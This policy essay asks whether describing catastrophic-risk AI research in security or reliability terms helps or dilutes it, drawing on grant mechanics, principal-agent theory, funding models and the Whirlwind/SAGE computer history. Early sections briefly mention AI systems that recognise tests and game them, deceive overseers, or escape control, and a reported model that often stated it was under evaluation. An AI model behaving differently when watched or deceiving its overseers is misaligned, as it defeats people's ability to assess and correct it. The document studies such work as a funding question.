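# Does framing catastrophic-risk AI research in near-term policy language help it or dilute it?

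## The question and the terms it needs

Catastrophic-risk AI research is meant to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. Researchers often seek public money for it, but governments seldom budget for the problem under that name. Applicants therefore tend to write in near-term policy language, meaning terms for problems a government already recognises and pays to solve, such as security, reliability or competitiveness. Some people think this wins support for work that would otherwise get none, while others think the work slowly turns into whatever the funder already wanted.

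A researcher might want to know whether a highly capable AI would deceive its overseers by behaving well during tests and differently afterwards. *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, covers this question in different words. Under "Predictive Evaluation for Mission Assurance", DARPA seeks tests that still work on agents able to recognise a test and game it. Under "Secure Sandboxing for Agentic AI", it seeks ways to contain a system whose learned goals have diverged from what its operators intended. Both headings belong to a research area subtitled "Ensuring Reliable Performance". The researcher could use "trustworthy" as well as "secure" to describe her work, since Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy behind *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, features a project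 on eliciting and testing deception.

So she can write an honest application in either vocabulary. If it is funded, she might run the experiment she had in mind, or she might spend three years finding out whether a military planning tool copes with missing data, which is worth knowing but is not what she set out to learn.

### What the researchers study

Developers set an objective for a modern AI system instead of programming its behaviour line by line, and the system learns whatever scores well on that objective. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a boat-racing program that learned to circle one spot indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points instead of heading for the finish line.

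Alignment research is the part of catastrophic-risk AI research that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. DARPA distinguishes two ways this can fail. In goal misspecification, the training objective fails to capture what people wanted, as with the boat. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns something that works in training but goes badly wrong in a new situation. These failures don't matter much in a video game, but they matter more in a system that can make long plans, act on computer networks and tell when someone is testing it.

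"Control" and "loss of control" are terms related to alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) uses "control" for monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary. It uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which advanced AI comes to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". People might cause this passively by handing over one decision after another, or a system might actively undermine the measures meant to restrain it. Catastrophic-risk AI research covers all of this, as well as preventing people from using AI for mass killing, for instance by developing biological weapons.

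Some of the field now rests on observation. Casper and Mindermann report that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, concluded that its tests of Anthropic's model Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often stated that it was under evaluation. This is good evidence that the measurement problem exists, but much weaker evidence about how a far more capable system would behave. Casper and Mindermann themselves describe loss-of-control assessment as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

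### Why a public funder may hesitate

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor define a speculative risk as one where nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no further observation is likely to reveal whether one will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk they discuss. Their main reason is that organisations try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail long before it held any power.

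A sceptic need not refuse the grant, because on this definition a speculative risk is one that research can resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor favour more funding for research on AI risks, though they want the money to go to questions that current safety research neglects, such as how attackers use AI. They also call deception by AI systems "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", which our researcher could quote in her application.

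*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes that anyone can separate out a set of "speculative" risks and then give them low priority. Officials cannot settle the matter by asking experts either, because expert views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific assessment.

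Officials also have to account for what they spend. A mission agency, a public body that funds research to serve a practical task such as defence or health, must connect each project to that task. General research money may also be shrinking while AI money grows. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that the White House's senior science adviser said overall federal research funding would decline in 2027. Applicants then have a strong reason to describe their work in the terms used for AI funding.

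### How a public grant works

The procedure at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) is a fair guide to the usual stages of grant funding. The agency announces a funding opportunity, usually in a solicitation, a document in which the funder says what it will pay for and how it will judge proposals. Applicants have at least 90 days to respond. A programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator at the agency, checks that each proposal follows the rules and may return it without review if it doesn't. In most cases, at least three outside experts then assess the proposal for intellectual merit and "broader impacts", or potential effect on society. The solicitation may add other criteria.

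The reviewers advise the programme officer, who weighs their opinions against the rest of the portfolio and the special objectives of the programme, then recommends to a division director whether to fund the proposal. NSF warns applicants that a full set of "excellent" ratings does not guarantee an award. After the director agrees, a grants officer commits the money. The grant runs for a fixed term, and a researcher who wants to continue must apply again, perhaps for a renewal or under a new solicitation with different wording.

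Framing can enter this process in three places:

- The proposal. The applicant chooses the title, the account of the problem and the claimed benefit to society. She can change all of these in an afternoon without touching the experiment.
- The solicitation. Here the funder does the framing, and it binds every applicant. In NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), officials ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries, whereas AI Forge has adversarial robustness as one of its three areas. A word that opens one programme can close another.
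- The name and remit of the funding body. These influence which solicitations officials write, whom they hire and what ministers or legislators expect to see for the money. They are also the hardest to reverse.

An institute and the research it funds can be described in different terms. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, yet *The Alignment Project*, which the institute runs, names alignment in its title and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. An applicant could describe a deception experiment plainly, without recasting it as security research, because the institute had already adopted the language of security.

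### Four things that get confused

Dual framing means presenting one piece of research as serving both the researchers' own aim and an aim the funder already has. Our researcher does this if she writes that her tests will reveal hidden deception in future systems and also show a commander whether to rely on a present one. Both claims can be true. NSF funded a Harvard project with a similar dual framing in its title, which ends "Near and Long Term".

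Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, describe the same arrangement on the scale of national policy. They call it an incompletely theorised agreement, a term from constitutional law for people backing one course of action for different reasons without settling their disagreement. It suits cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical need is urgent. They note two risks. The parties never work out the limits of their agreement, so it may break down without warning when circumstances change. And if they agree only on a vague principle, such as responsible AI, they may get no concrete action and lose the chance to argue the matter out. For a grant, then, agreeing on a particular experiment is more useful than agreeing on a term such as "trustworthy".

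Relabelling changes the description of the research but not the research itself. Casper and Mindermann's document includes a note for policymakers that "translates" the research agenda into policy areas. The note lists tests for systems that conceal their abilities alongside child safety and consumer protection. Each entry gives section numbers from the scientific text, where a reader can find the same research problem.

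Goal drift is a shift in what a project or programme tries to achieve, from its original aim towards the funder's. Suppose our researcher wins her grant with a test for deception. At the first renewal, she adapts the test to logistics software because that is what the agency uses. At the second, she drops the deception component because the software has never shown any deception, and instead measures how well the software recovers from faulty sensor data. Each step is reasonable, and nobody ordered her to stop studying deception.

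Dilution is a fall in the share of money under a label that reaches the research the label was created for. It concerns a whole budget, so it can occur even if no individual researcher drifts. If a government sets up an alignment fund and later opens it to work on spam filters and medical chatbots, the alignment researchers may keep doing the same work while their share of the fund shrinks.

Drift can be in the right direction. Facts change, and a programme that never changed its aim would be a bad one. In the 2026 edition of the Singapore document, Casper and Mindermann raised "societal resilience", or preparing society to withstand AI failures and misuse, to a fourth main division of the agenda. They did so because a growing number of incidents had shown, they wrote, that prevention alone was not enough. If a funder had been asking for resilience at the same time, the change would have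 looked like drift from outside but would still have been sound. A good change of aim is one that researchers can trace to something they learned about the problem and would have made with unrestricted money.

### Five questions for every case

The same questions apply to a weather forecaster on a military contract and to an alignment researcher on a security grant.

1. What was the aim before the money came? A proposal is poor evidence, since the applicant wrote it to win. Earlier papers, private letters and founding documents are better.
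2. What did the funder think it was buying? On the web page for DARPA's *AI Forge*, the agency offers the hypothesis that the research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. In the longer guide it also speaks of "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". An alignment researcher would recognise the second purpose as her own. She may have no interest in the first, or may even fear it.
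3. Who chose projects and judged success? DARPA plans to give the job of identifying, funding and managing projects to a forum of companies, universities and government bodies. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, an organisation called Riverside Research posts the solicitations to the forum's members. People who choose projects can alter a field without altering a word of its official aims.
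4. What work was done? The answer lies in the experiments and publications. Project titles are part of the framing and cannot be used to check it.
5. What happened when the funder's priority changed? DARPA intends to revise its list of challenges every six months, so for AI Forge this may not take long to find out.

The fifth question is usually the most informative. As long as the researcher and the funder want the same experiment, a grant that protects the original aim produces the same work as a grant that is replacing it. An observer can tell the two grants apart only after the two aims require different experiments.

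### What "help" and "dilute" would look like

Near-term policy framing helps catastrophic-risk AI research if more of that research gets done than would have been done without the framing. It dilutes the research if a smaller share of the funding under the research's label goes to it. Both can happen at once, because help is measured as an amount of research and dilution as a proportion of funding.

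Suppose a government runs a £10 million-a-year alignment fund, and £8 million of it reaches alignment research. Officials rename it a fund for secure AI, and it grows to £40 million, of which £12 million reaches alignment research. The share has fallen from 80% to 30%, which is severe dilution, but the amount has risen by half. If the old fund would have continued unchanged, the renaming gained alignment research an extra £4 million a year. If only £2 million of the £40 million had reached it, the field would have lost £6 million a year. But if the treasury had been about to close the old fund, even that £2 million would count as help.

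The answer therefore depends on what would have happened without the policy framing, which nobody can observe directly. Comparable fields that kept their own vocabulary provide some evidence, as do funding levels before and after a change of name. But funding is only a proxy for help. Better signs are experiments that bear on the original question (a finding that a system does not deceive its overseers counts as much as a finding that it does), trained people who stay with the subject, and work that continues after the funder's attention shifts. Signs of dilution include reviewers who reward other things and newcomers who adopt the label but work on something else.

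A keyword search for "alignment" misses alignment research that some applicants describe as security, and it includes ordinary reliability work that others describe as alignment when alignment is in fashion. The only way to correct the resulting count is to read what the researchers did.

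## Arguments for and against near-term framing, and a model of each

The argument for near-term framing has four premises:

1. People can support one piece of research for different reasons.
2. The research gives the funder something it already wants, besides serving the researchers' own aim.
3. The funder would pay less, or nothing, for that aim under its own name.
4. After the money arrives, the researchers can keep pursuing the aim.

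If all four are true, near-term framing gets more catastrophic-risk AI research done. Advocates have focused mostly on why a funder would pay for the work. Critics who fear dilution mostly doubt that researchers can keep to their aim once they are funded.

### Agreeing on a project without agreeing on the reasons

Stix and Maas proposed incompletely theorised agreements to scholars of AI policy, some of whom worried about present harms and others about advanced future systems. They thought that if the field quarrelled, policymakers would treat its members as rival interest groups instead of experts. One precedent they cite is the campaign against anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Its scientists agreed closely on concrete policy goals, stayed in contact with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Their counterexample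 is nanotechnology, where a public dispute between scientists arguably reduced the field's political influence.

Two scholars can agree on something quite specific for different reasons. Both might want AI researchers to take more care before publishing risky results, one because criminals could use them next month and the other because she fears the open development of far more advanced systems.

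Grants differ from these cases because one party holds the money and writes the terms, whereas Stix and Maas describe two groups of scholars who approach a government together. In a grant, the sudden breakdown they warn of would therefore hurt the applicant more than the funder. She may lose her laboratory's income, while scholars who fall out can go back to their separate campaigns.

Stix and Maas also call such an agreement a stopgap. Two parties who settle early on policy X may never have the conversation that would have led both to prefer policy Y. Suppose alignment researchers and a security agency quickly agree to test whether chatbots leak dangerous information. The agency gets its tests, and nobody explains to its officials why they might care about loss of control for its own sake. Stix and Maas advise tying any agreement to specific outputs, such as a certification scheme with named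 safety tests, so that the parties don't settle for a vague principle.

### Benefits the funder already wants

Baum (2015) argues in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* that one action can serve two aims. Baum accepts that preventing a catastrophe would benefit people thousands or millions of years from now, but doubts that this moves many people to act. In one study Baum cites, people discounted lives saved 20 years later at 25% a year, which makes saving one life today worth as much as saving about 87 in 20 years.

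Baum suggests appealing to what people already care about. Most of the catastrophes could happen soon, so preventing them protects people now alive. Many precautions also have co-benefits, a term from climate policy for benefits other than an action's intended one. Officials can also build precautions into their existing work, as when a town considers storm surges in its ordinary planning. Pandemics are the clearest case because public health services respond to outbreaks of every size, so improving them makes sense whether or not a pandemic could end civilisation. Baum thinks people could probably reduce a large majority of total catastrophic risk without mentioning the far future, but this is an impression from a survey of risks, and Baum asks for quantitative work to check it.

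The co-benefit Baum offers for AI is weaker. An AI reliably friendly to humanity could help with other social problems, which would make it attractive even to people who see no danger in AI. But that benefit comes only after the whole problem is solved, and an agency judging a three-year grant wants a benefit sooner.

Baum also concedes that some precautions, such as abandoning a dangerous technology altogether, are so burdensome that only benefits to the far future could justify them. This is awkward for alignment researchers, because an agency that wants to use more AI sees much less benefit in research showing that nobody should build a certain kind of system than in a test that makes systems dependable.

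Near-term reasons can be sincere, however. According to *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk. The paper rejects the argument from future generations as a basis for democratic policy because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. If this is right, protecting living voters is the proper reason for an official to fund alignment research.

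### National security as common ground

*When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) makes the proposal closest to this report's subject. Fox, of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, thought the public was paying too little attention to AI for politicians to risk costly safety rules. Money for alignment research was a smaller request, and Fox wanted governments to justify it as protection against national security threats, because people of every party want to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, engineered pandemics and loss of control.

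Fox estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment. That figure included $176 million for philanthropy, industry and universities, $100 million for government AI safety institutes, and a generous margin for error. A Global Alignment Fund would receive 1% of government research and development spending from 11 countries, which Fox estimated would raise the total almost tenfold. The figures are rough, but even if existing spending were twice as high, the fund would raise it about fivefold.

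Fox's definition of alignment is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. It covers "basically anything that increases societal control over powerful AI" and reduces potentially catastrophic risks. One example Fox gives is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions. Officials could spend the entire fund on jailbreak resistance and stay within its terms. Such a broad definition makes the proposal easy to support, but it also makes dilution hard to detect.

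Fox does give a good reason for keeping the original question in view. Alignment may turn out to be impossible, and if a large effort to solve it failed, policymakers would need to know. They could not learn this from a fund that had spent its money on easier problems.

### Two fears about the same money

Many alignment researchers fear that funders will pay for work that resembles theirs but misses the central problem. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* describes how this happened with the name "AI safety". People worried about extinction used it for their subject, and then groups with smaller concerns adopted it. A new name helps only temporarily, because if it attracts money, other people have a reason to use it too.

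Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also worried about reputation. If companies use alignment methods to make their chatbots extremely cautious, frustrated users may conclude that alignment means making AI inoffensive. Casper agreed about the backlash but disputed the general idea that existential safety work is separate from near-term work. Where the two overlap, some of what looks like dilution is alignment research done on present systems. The overlap surely varies between projects, so general arguments about the two fields are not enough to predict how a particular programme will turn out.

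Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, have the opposite worry. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that works on the present effects of AI on people's rights, they object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people. The product exceeds any present harm, so discrimination or bad working conditions always come second. They think this reasoning directs attention and resources away from those harms, and that companies find it convenient because it does not interfere with their current business. They point to $336 million for AI safety from the funder Open Philanthropy, and to the British Alignment Project.

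Those sums show that alignment research receives money, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to research on present harms. The objection to multiplying by future generations also doesn't apply to the ordinary cost-benefit case, which counts people alive now. Survey researchers have tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, but distracting the public is different from reducing grant budgets.

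But near-term framing can make alignment researchers compete with people who study present harms. If our researcher wins money from a fixed budget for accountable AI, less is left for someone studying discrimination by hiring software. The two would not have competed if she had applied to a separate alignment fund. So a framing that helps alignment research may dilute someone else's programme, and AlgorithmWatch would have good grounds to complain.

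*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) found that people in the two camps disagree about whether and how much they compete for resources, though they support many of the same policies. It also criticises the usual labels, because bias will be a problem for the foreseeable future and loss of control could cause serious harm within a decade. The "near-term" in near-term policy language therefore refers to present budgets rather than when the harm occurs.

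### Stating both aims or hiding one

Some critics would object to near-term framing even if it brought in more money. Leahy and Gabe, who want to halt progress towards artificial general intelligence, consider hiding a belief to be lying if it predictably leads people to believe something false. They were writing about people who privately want a halt but publicly promote milder measures. A commenter replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as she doesn't misrepresent her preference elsewhere.

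The reply works for a campaigner, but a grant applicant is also selling something. Consider three applications from our researcher to the military agency:

- She writes that her tests will show commanders when to trust a planning tool, and that she also wants to learn whether future systems could deceive their overseers.
- She mentions only the planning tool. Her published papers explain her interest in deception, and she will deliver the tests she has promised.
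- She mentions only the planning tool, and intends to spend most of the grant on something that will be no use to the agency.

The first is dual framing and conceals nothing. The second is acceptable if the official would have made the same decision knowing her full purpose. If the official would have refused or asked for different work, she got the money because of what she left out. The third is deception about what the public is paying for.

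An omission that is harmless in one application can do harm when many applications make it. If no application or budget mentions loss of control, voters and legislators cannot decide whether to pay for preventing it, and sceptics cannot object. The discussion in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* raises the related problem that people who keep quiet about their beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest. One participant agreed but had become more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington.

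*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, by Soares, argues that concealing concern about extinction is also ineffective, because listeners notice when a speaker's arguments don't quite match the speaker's concerns, and because measures against deepfakes will not stop a superintelligence. Soares grants that the problems overlap somewhat. He recalls a dinner at which guests raised AI-assisted terrorism and an elected official answered that he was more worried about AI systems that improve themselves and wipe out humanity. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares adds that people take a danger more seriously when the speaker doesn't seem ashamed of believing in it.

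An advocate's anecdotes are weak evidence, but some figures are also available. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year and that 112 supported its campaign, which explicitly mentions extinction risk. Alfour also credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026. A commenter on *The Spectre* doubted that politicians' signatures show the approach is working, and a politician does risk very little by signing. Another limitation is that ControlAI was asking for regulation, not research money. Still, the figures are evidence against the assumption that officials will dismiss anyone who mentions extinction. Fox's proposal rested partly on low public attention in March 2025, which Fox expected to change.

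Openness also has a practical advantage for the researcher. If her application names the deception question, a reviewer can ask about it at renewal, and she can point to the application when she objects to a proposal to drop it.

### Governments as principals, scientists as agents

In economics, principal-agent theory covers situations in which one person, the principal, pays another, the agent, to do something the principal cannot easily check. Guston (1996), in *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy*, applied the theory to research by asking how non-scientists can get scientists to do what citizens have decided. The government is the principal, and the scientists are agents who know far more than it does about their work.

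In *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), Guston used insurance to explain the two resulting problems. Adverse selection occurs because people in poor health have the most reason to buy health insurance, and the insurer cannot easily tell who they are. Moral hazard arises after the contract begins, as when fire insurance gives an owner a reason to burn down a building. A research funder may likewise choose the wrong applicant, or fail to notice that the right one is doing something other than what she promised.

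Peer review reduces adverse selection, because other scientists can judge an applicant better than an official can. After the Second World War, the American government relied largely on trust to deal with moral hazard. Guston dates the end of that arrangement to around 1980, when Congress began to demand procedures against misconduct and gave universities and researchers rights in their inventions. Evaluators then came to judge the economic contribution of research by patents, licences and royalties.

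Researchers and funders can see the same monitoring differently. An agency that pays for dependable planning software regards work on hypothetical future systems as moral hazard, and its checks prevent that work. The researcher sees those checks as a cause of goal drift. Her complaint is legitimate if she stated both aims and the agency accepted them but enforces only one, but not if she concealed her interest in future systems, because the agency is then getting the work it paid for.

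Braun and Guston (2003), in *Principal–agent theory and research policy*, note that principals can also break the agreement, by failing to deliver the resources they promised. They also describe a third party, the funding agency, which acts for policymakers but depends on scientists for knowledge and cooperation. Scientists' interests seemed to dominate these agencies after the war, but by 2003 Braun and Guston thought political interests were increasingly dominant. A programme officer who understands alignment research can defend it to ministers, but her successor may not want to.

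They also report a simple game devised by the science policy scholar Barend van der Meulen, in which the government either trusts or monitors and the scientist either complies or does not. If the government trusts, the scientist may be tempted not to comply, which gives the government a reason to monitor. Once the scientist complies, monitoring looks like a waste of money, so the government is inclined to trust again. No combination is stable in a single round. If the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time, they can settle into cooperation, which is a reason to prefer long programmes over a series of short grants with changing terms.

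### Why effort moves to the measured task

This simple form of principal-agent theory assumes the agent has one task, but our researcher has two, the agency's reliability milestones and her own question about deception. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied agents with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. They begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression.

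In their model, the agent's effort on her tasks produces signals that the principal can observe, each containing some random error. The principal pays a fixed sum plus a chosen rate for each signal. The agent's payoff is

expected pay − cost of effort − ½ × r × variance of pay

where r measures how much she dislikes risk. Paying by a noisy signal makes her income less certain, so the principal has to compensate her for the risk.

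Holmstrom and Milgrom then assume that how burdensome the agent finds her work depends only on the total attention she gives her tasks. Paying her at a higher rate for one task now draws her attention away from the others. They conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the less a principal should reward the tasks that compete with it. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even when part of the job can be measured well.

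In a simplified version, an hour spent on milestones improves our researcher's prospects of renewal by an amount worth α to her, and an hour on the deception question is worth v because she cares about the answer. If both hours take the same effort and α is greater than v, she does best to spend all her time on milestones. In practice she would shift gradually, because the tenth hour on a milestone is worth less than the first. But the agency can move her away from the deception question just by making milestones count for more, without forbidding anything.

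Holmstrom and Milgrom's results suggest two remedies. A funder can pay a fixed sum with few performance conditions, as in a fellowship, but must then go back to trusting the researcher. Or it can put easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, which for a research agency could mean separate grants with separate reviewers. A funder could also measure alignment research better, for example by checking whether a test finds deceptive behaviour that somebody has deliberately trained into a model.

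The theory fits paid employees better than scientists, who also work for reputation and out of curiosity. In the simplified version, those motives make v larger. A researcher with a secure post and a strong interest in the original question should therefore drift less than a junior colleague whose salary depends on renewal.

### A selection example

Even if no researcher changes her plans, a funder can change what a field works on by choosing which projects to fund. As an illustration, suppose reviewers score each proposal on near-term merit and fund the top 10%. They ignore its long-term value, meaning its contribution to preventing catastrophe. Both merit and long-term value follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations, with about two-thirds of proposals within one standard deviation of the average.

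The funded projects average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on near-term merit. Their average long-term value is 1.75 times the correlation between the two quantities, which ranges from −1 (they move in exactly opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (they move together exactly).

| Correlation | Average long-term value of funded projects | Share of funded projects in the top tenth for long-term value |
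|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.88 | 32% |
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| −0.3 | −0.53 | 3% |

With a correlation of 0.5, near-term selection favours valuable alignment projects, although a funder selecting directly for long-term value would do better, with an average of +1.75. With no correlation, near-term selection does no better than a lottery, and at −0.3 it does worse. A negative correlation could arise if the agency gave high scores to research that speeds up the use of AI and low scores to research that might give reasons for delay.

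The correlation determines whether the funded projects are better or worse than the average proposal, and the success rate affects the size of the difference. If the funder accepted only the top 1%, the averages would be about +1.33, 0 and −0.80. Stronger competition increases the benefit of near-term selection when the aims agree and the harm when they conflict.

Reviewers who know about both aims can do better. If the two scores are uncorrelated and reviewers weight them equally, the funded projects average about +1.24 on each. The funder gives up some near-term merit and gains a good deal of long-term value. With a correlation of −0.3, the projects would still average about +1.04 on each. The calculation assumes that reviewers can judge long-term value accurately, which is optimistic, but they cannot judge it at all if applicants leave it out.

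### A budget example

The amount of money matters as well as the choice of projects. Suppose, again for illustration, that a government could create a fund explicitly for alignment research that spends $30 million a year. It could instead create a broad programme for secure and trustworthy AI that spends $200 million a year, of which 20% initially goes to alignment research. That share shrinks by 30% a year as other applicants learn to use the label and reviewers start to prefer quicker results.

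| Year | Explicit fund | Broad programme: alignment research | Alignment share of broad programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 million | $40 million | 20% |
| 2 | $30 million | $28 million | 14% |
| 3 | $30 million | $19.6 million | 9.8% |
| Total | $90 million | $87.6 million | |

The broad programme is ahead of the explicit fund after two years but slightly behind after three, so a government that reviewed it early would call it a success. If alignment research's share kept shrinking at the same rate, the programme would never give it more than about $133 million in total, and the explicit fund would pass that sum in its fifth year.

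Which programme gives alignment research more money over three years depends on how much it receives at the start and how quickly its share falls. The totals would be equal if the share shrank by about 27.5% a year. If it shrank by 10% a year, the broad programme would supply $108.4 million, much more than the alternative.

This comparison assumes that the government would create the explicit fund. If that is uncertain, the fund's expected total is its full total multiplied by the chance of getting it. Over three years, the broad programme gives alignment research more money on average unless that chance is above about 97%. Over ten years, the broad programme supplies about $130 million and the explicit fund $300 million, so the explicit fund gives more on average if its chance of being created and surviving is above about 43%.

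## Computers and weather forecasting under military sponsorship

For much of the twentieth century the American armed forces paid for research whose leaders had aims of their own. Historians have described three such cases in detail: the Whirlwind computer project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the first weather forecasts by computer, and the computing office of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA).

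Case histories are good evidence of how events unfolded and in what order. With dated letters and contracts, a historian can work out whether the research changed before the funding did, who proposed the change and who objected. But three cases can't show how often researchers keep their own aims while taking a sponsor's money. Scholars write about the origins of the Internet because everyone uses it, while few would write about an obscure project, such as a Navy contract that moved a mathematician onto gunnery tables in 1952 and ended two years later.

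The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of federal support for computing, concedes that one cannot tell from history how the field would have developed without that support. It adds that a programme's success may depend as much on the particular people involved as on the money.

The sponsors also paid for much of the writing about this history. MITRE, a company that grew out of the Whirlwind group, gave Redmond and Smith the grant for *Project Whirlwind* (1975). A Defense Department contract led to Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill's history of ARPA's computing office, and DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, argues that the engineers who had staked their careers on air-defence computers became the most prominent narrators of that history, and that even critical historians adopted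 their idea of success. The dates and costs are probably sound, but the verdict that the money was well spent deserves more suspicion.

### A flight simulator that became an air-defence computer

In 1943 the US Navy was paying for a different ground trainer for each warplane model. Captain Luis de Florez, who ran its Special Devices Division, wanted a single machine that instructors could adjust to simulate any of several aircraft. MIT's aeronautical engineers wanted to enter wind-tunnel results for an aeroplane that nobody had built yet, put a pilot at the controls, and find out how the design would handle. Redmond and Smith describe these as "separate but mutually reinforcing reasons" for a common project, the Aircraft Stability and Control Analyzer, which began in 1944 with Navy money. The dual framing was open, since both parties had discussed a dual-purpose machine from the start.

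The analyser had to work in "real time", calculating how an aircraft would respond while the pilot was still moving the controls. No general-purpose electronic computer could yet do this. Around November 1945, the MIT group switched from analogue circuits, in which a varying voltage might stand for airspeed, to digital ones, according to History of Information's *Jay W. Forrester's Project Whirlwind*. *Whirlwind I (MIT, 1944-1959)*, a set of personal research notes, credits the idea to Perry Crawford, an MIT graduate on the Navy's staff who had seen the early computer ENIAC at work. If that is right, the first step away from the simulator came partly from within the Navy, the project's sponsor.

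Robert Everett, deputy to project leader Jay Forrester, wrote in *The Whirlwind I computer* that most of the project's effort had gone into the computer since about the beginning of 1947. The engineers scrapped the mock cockpit in late 1948, according to a slide presentation also titled *Project Whirlwind* (2021). Yet the Office of Naval Research, which by then held the contract, was still funding the project as a simulator for training pilots. It commissioned an assessment from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which reported unfavourably in 1949. Redmond and Smith record critics' complaints that the project had spent about $5 million in five years on a machine that hardly anyone except its builders could see a use for.

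After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Air Force wanted to track incoming bombers from radar reports as they flew, which required a real-time computer. According to a MITRE history (1972), the Valley Committee on air defence in 1950 was followed by the founding of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1951, which then took in the Whirlwind engineers. Their machine became the starting point for SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of computerised air-defence centres. Rozee (2015) writes in *The Air Force Goes Digital* that many people in the Air Force distrusted an automated system, so MIT had to win them over.

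Whether the original aim survived depends on whose aim is meant. The computer engineers got the machine they had come to want. The Navy never got its trainer, an example of what principal-agent theorists call moral hazard. The aeronautical engineers whose 1944 study had shown that the analyser was feasible never got it. They lost out to colleagues at the same university who were working on the same contract.

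The participants later remembered more continuity than this. Forrester and Everett (1990) wrote in *The Whirlwind computer project* that the work was dedicated to real-time control from the start, although its objectives shifted several times. Redmond and Smith wrote that the men set out in 1944 to build an aircraft simulator and achieved something "as different as it was unforeseen". Both statements can be true, because a simulator and an air-defence centre both need real-time control. But almost any series of changes will look consistent if the aim is described broadly enough. Researchers whose alignment programme ended up testing logistics software could just as truthfully say that it had always been about reliable AI.

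SAGE served the Air Force's own purpose, air defence, poorly. Volmar reports that a December 1955 plan called for 46 direction centres at a cost of $1.161 billion, but the Air Force built only 22. By 1962 the programme was costing $2 billion a year, and the Air Force was closing some centres before it had finished others, because the Soviet Union had invested in missiles instead of the bombers that SAGE was meant to stop. Defenders of SAGE point to its benefits for computing. The National Research Council credits it with advances in real-time computing and computer memory, and with training many of the people who later staffed the industry. Volmar answers that these benefits were not what the Air Force was paying for and that nobody could have promised them beforehand. The arrangement greatly helped computing research but was a bad purchase of air defence, and a legislator deciding whether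 to fund a similar one would have to consider both.

### Mutual orientation

In *The Closed World* (1996), the historian of technology Paul Edwards calls what happened at MIT "mutual orientation." Engineers described military uses for computers to justify their grants, while military agencies drew the engineers' attention to practical problems that computers might solve. After some years of this, both sides had goals that neither had started with.

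One episode of The Cache Flush (2023), a programmer's podcast, consists of readings from Edwards's book. In them, Edwards rejects the idea that military money was usually disinterested, because practical military objectives guided computing "down particular channels". But he also says that influence ran both ways, and that more often than not civilians were the ones who pushed to use computers on military problems.

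Mutual orientation complicates the idea of goal drift, which assumes that the funder's aim is fixed. If both aims move, an observer who finds them matching in 1955 cannot tell who adapted to whom. Only documents from before the funding began, and from intervals afterwards, can show this. Edwards's claim about channels is also hard to test because he never makes clear how computing would look today without the defence money, as *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers*, the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's review of four books on the history of the Internet, points out.

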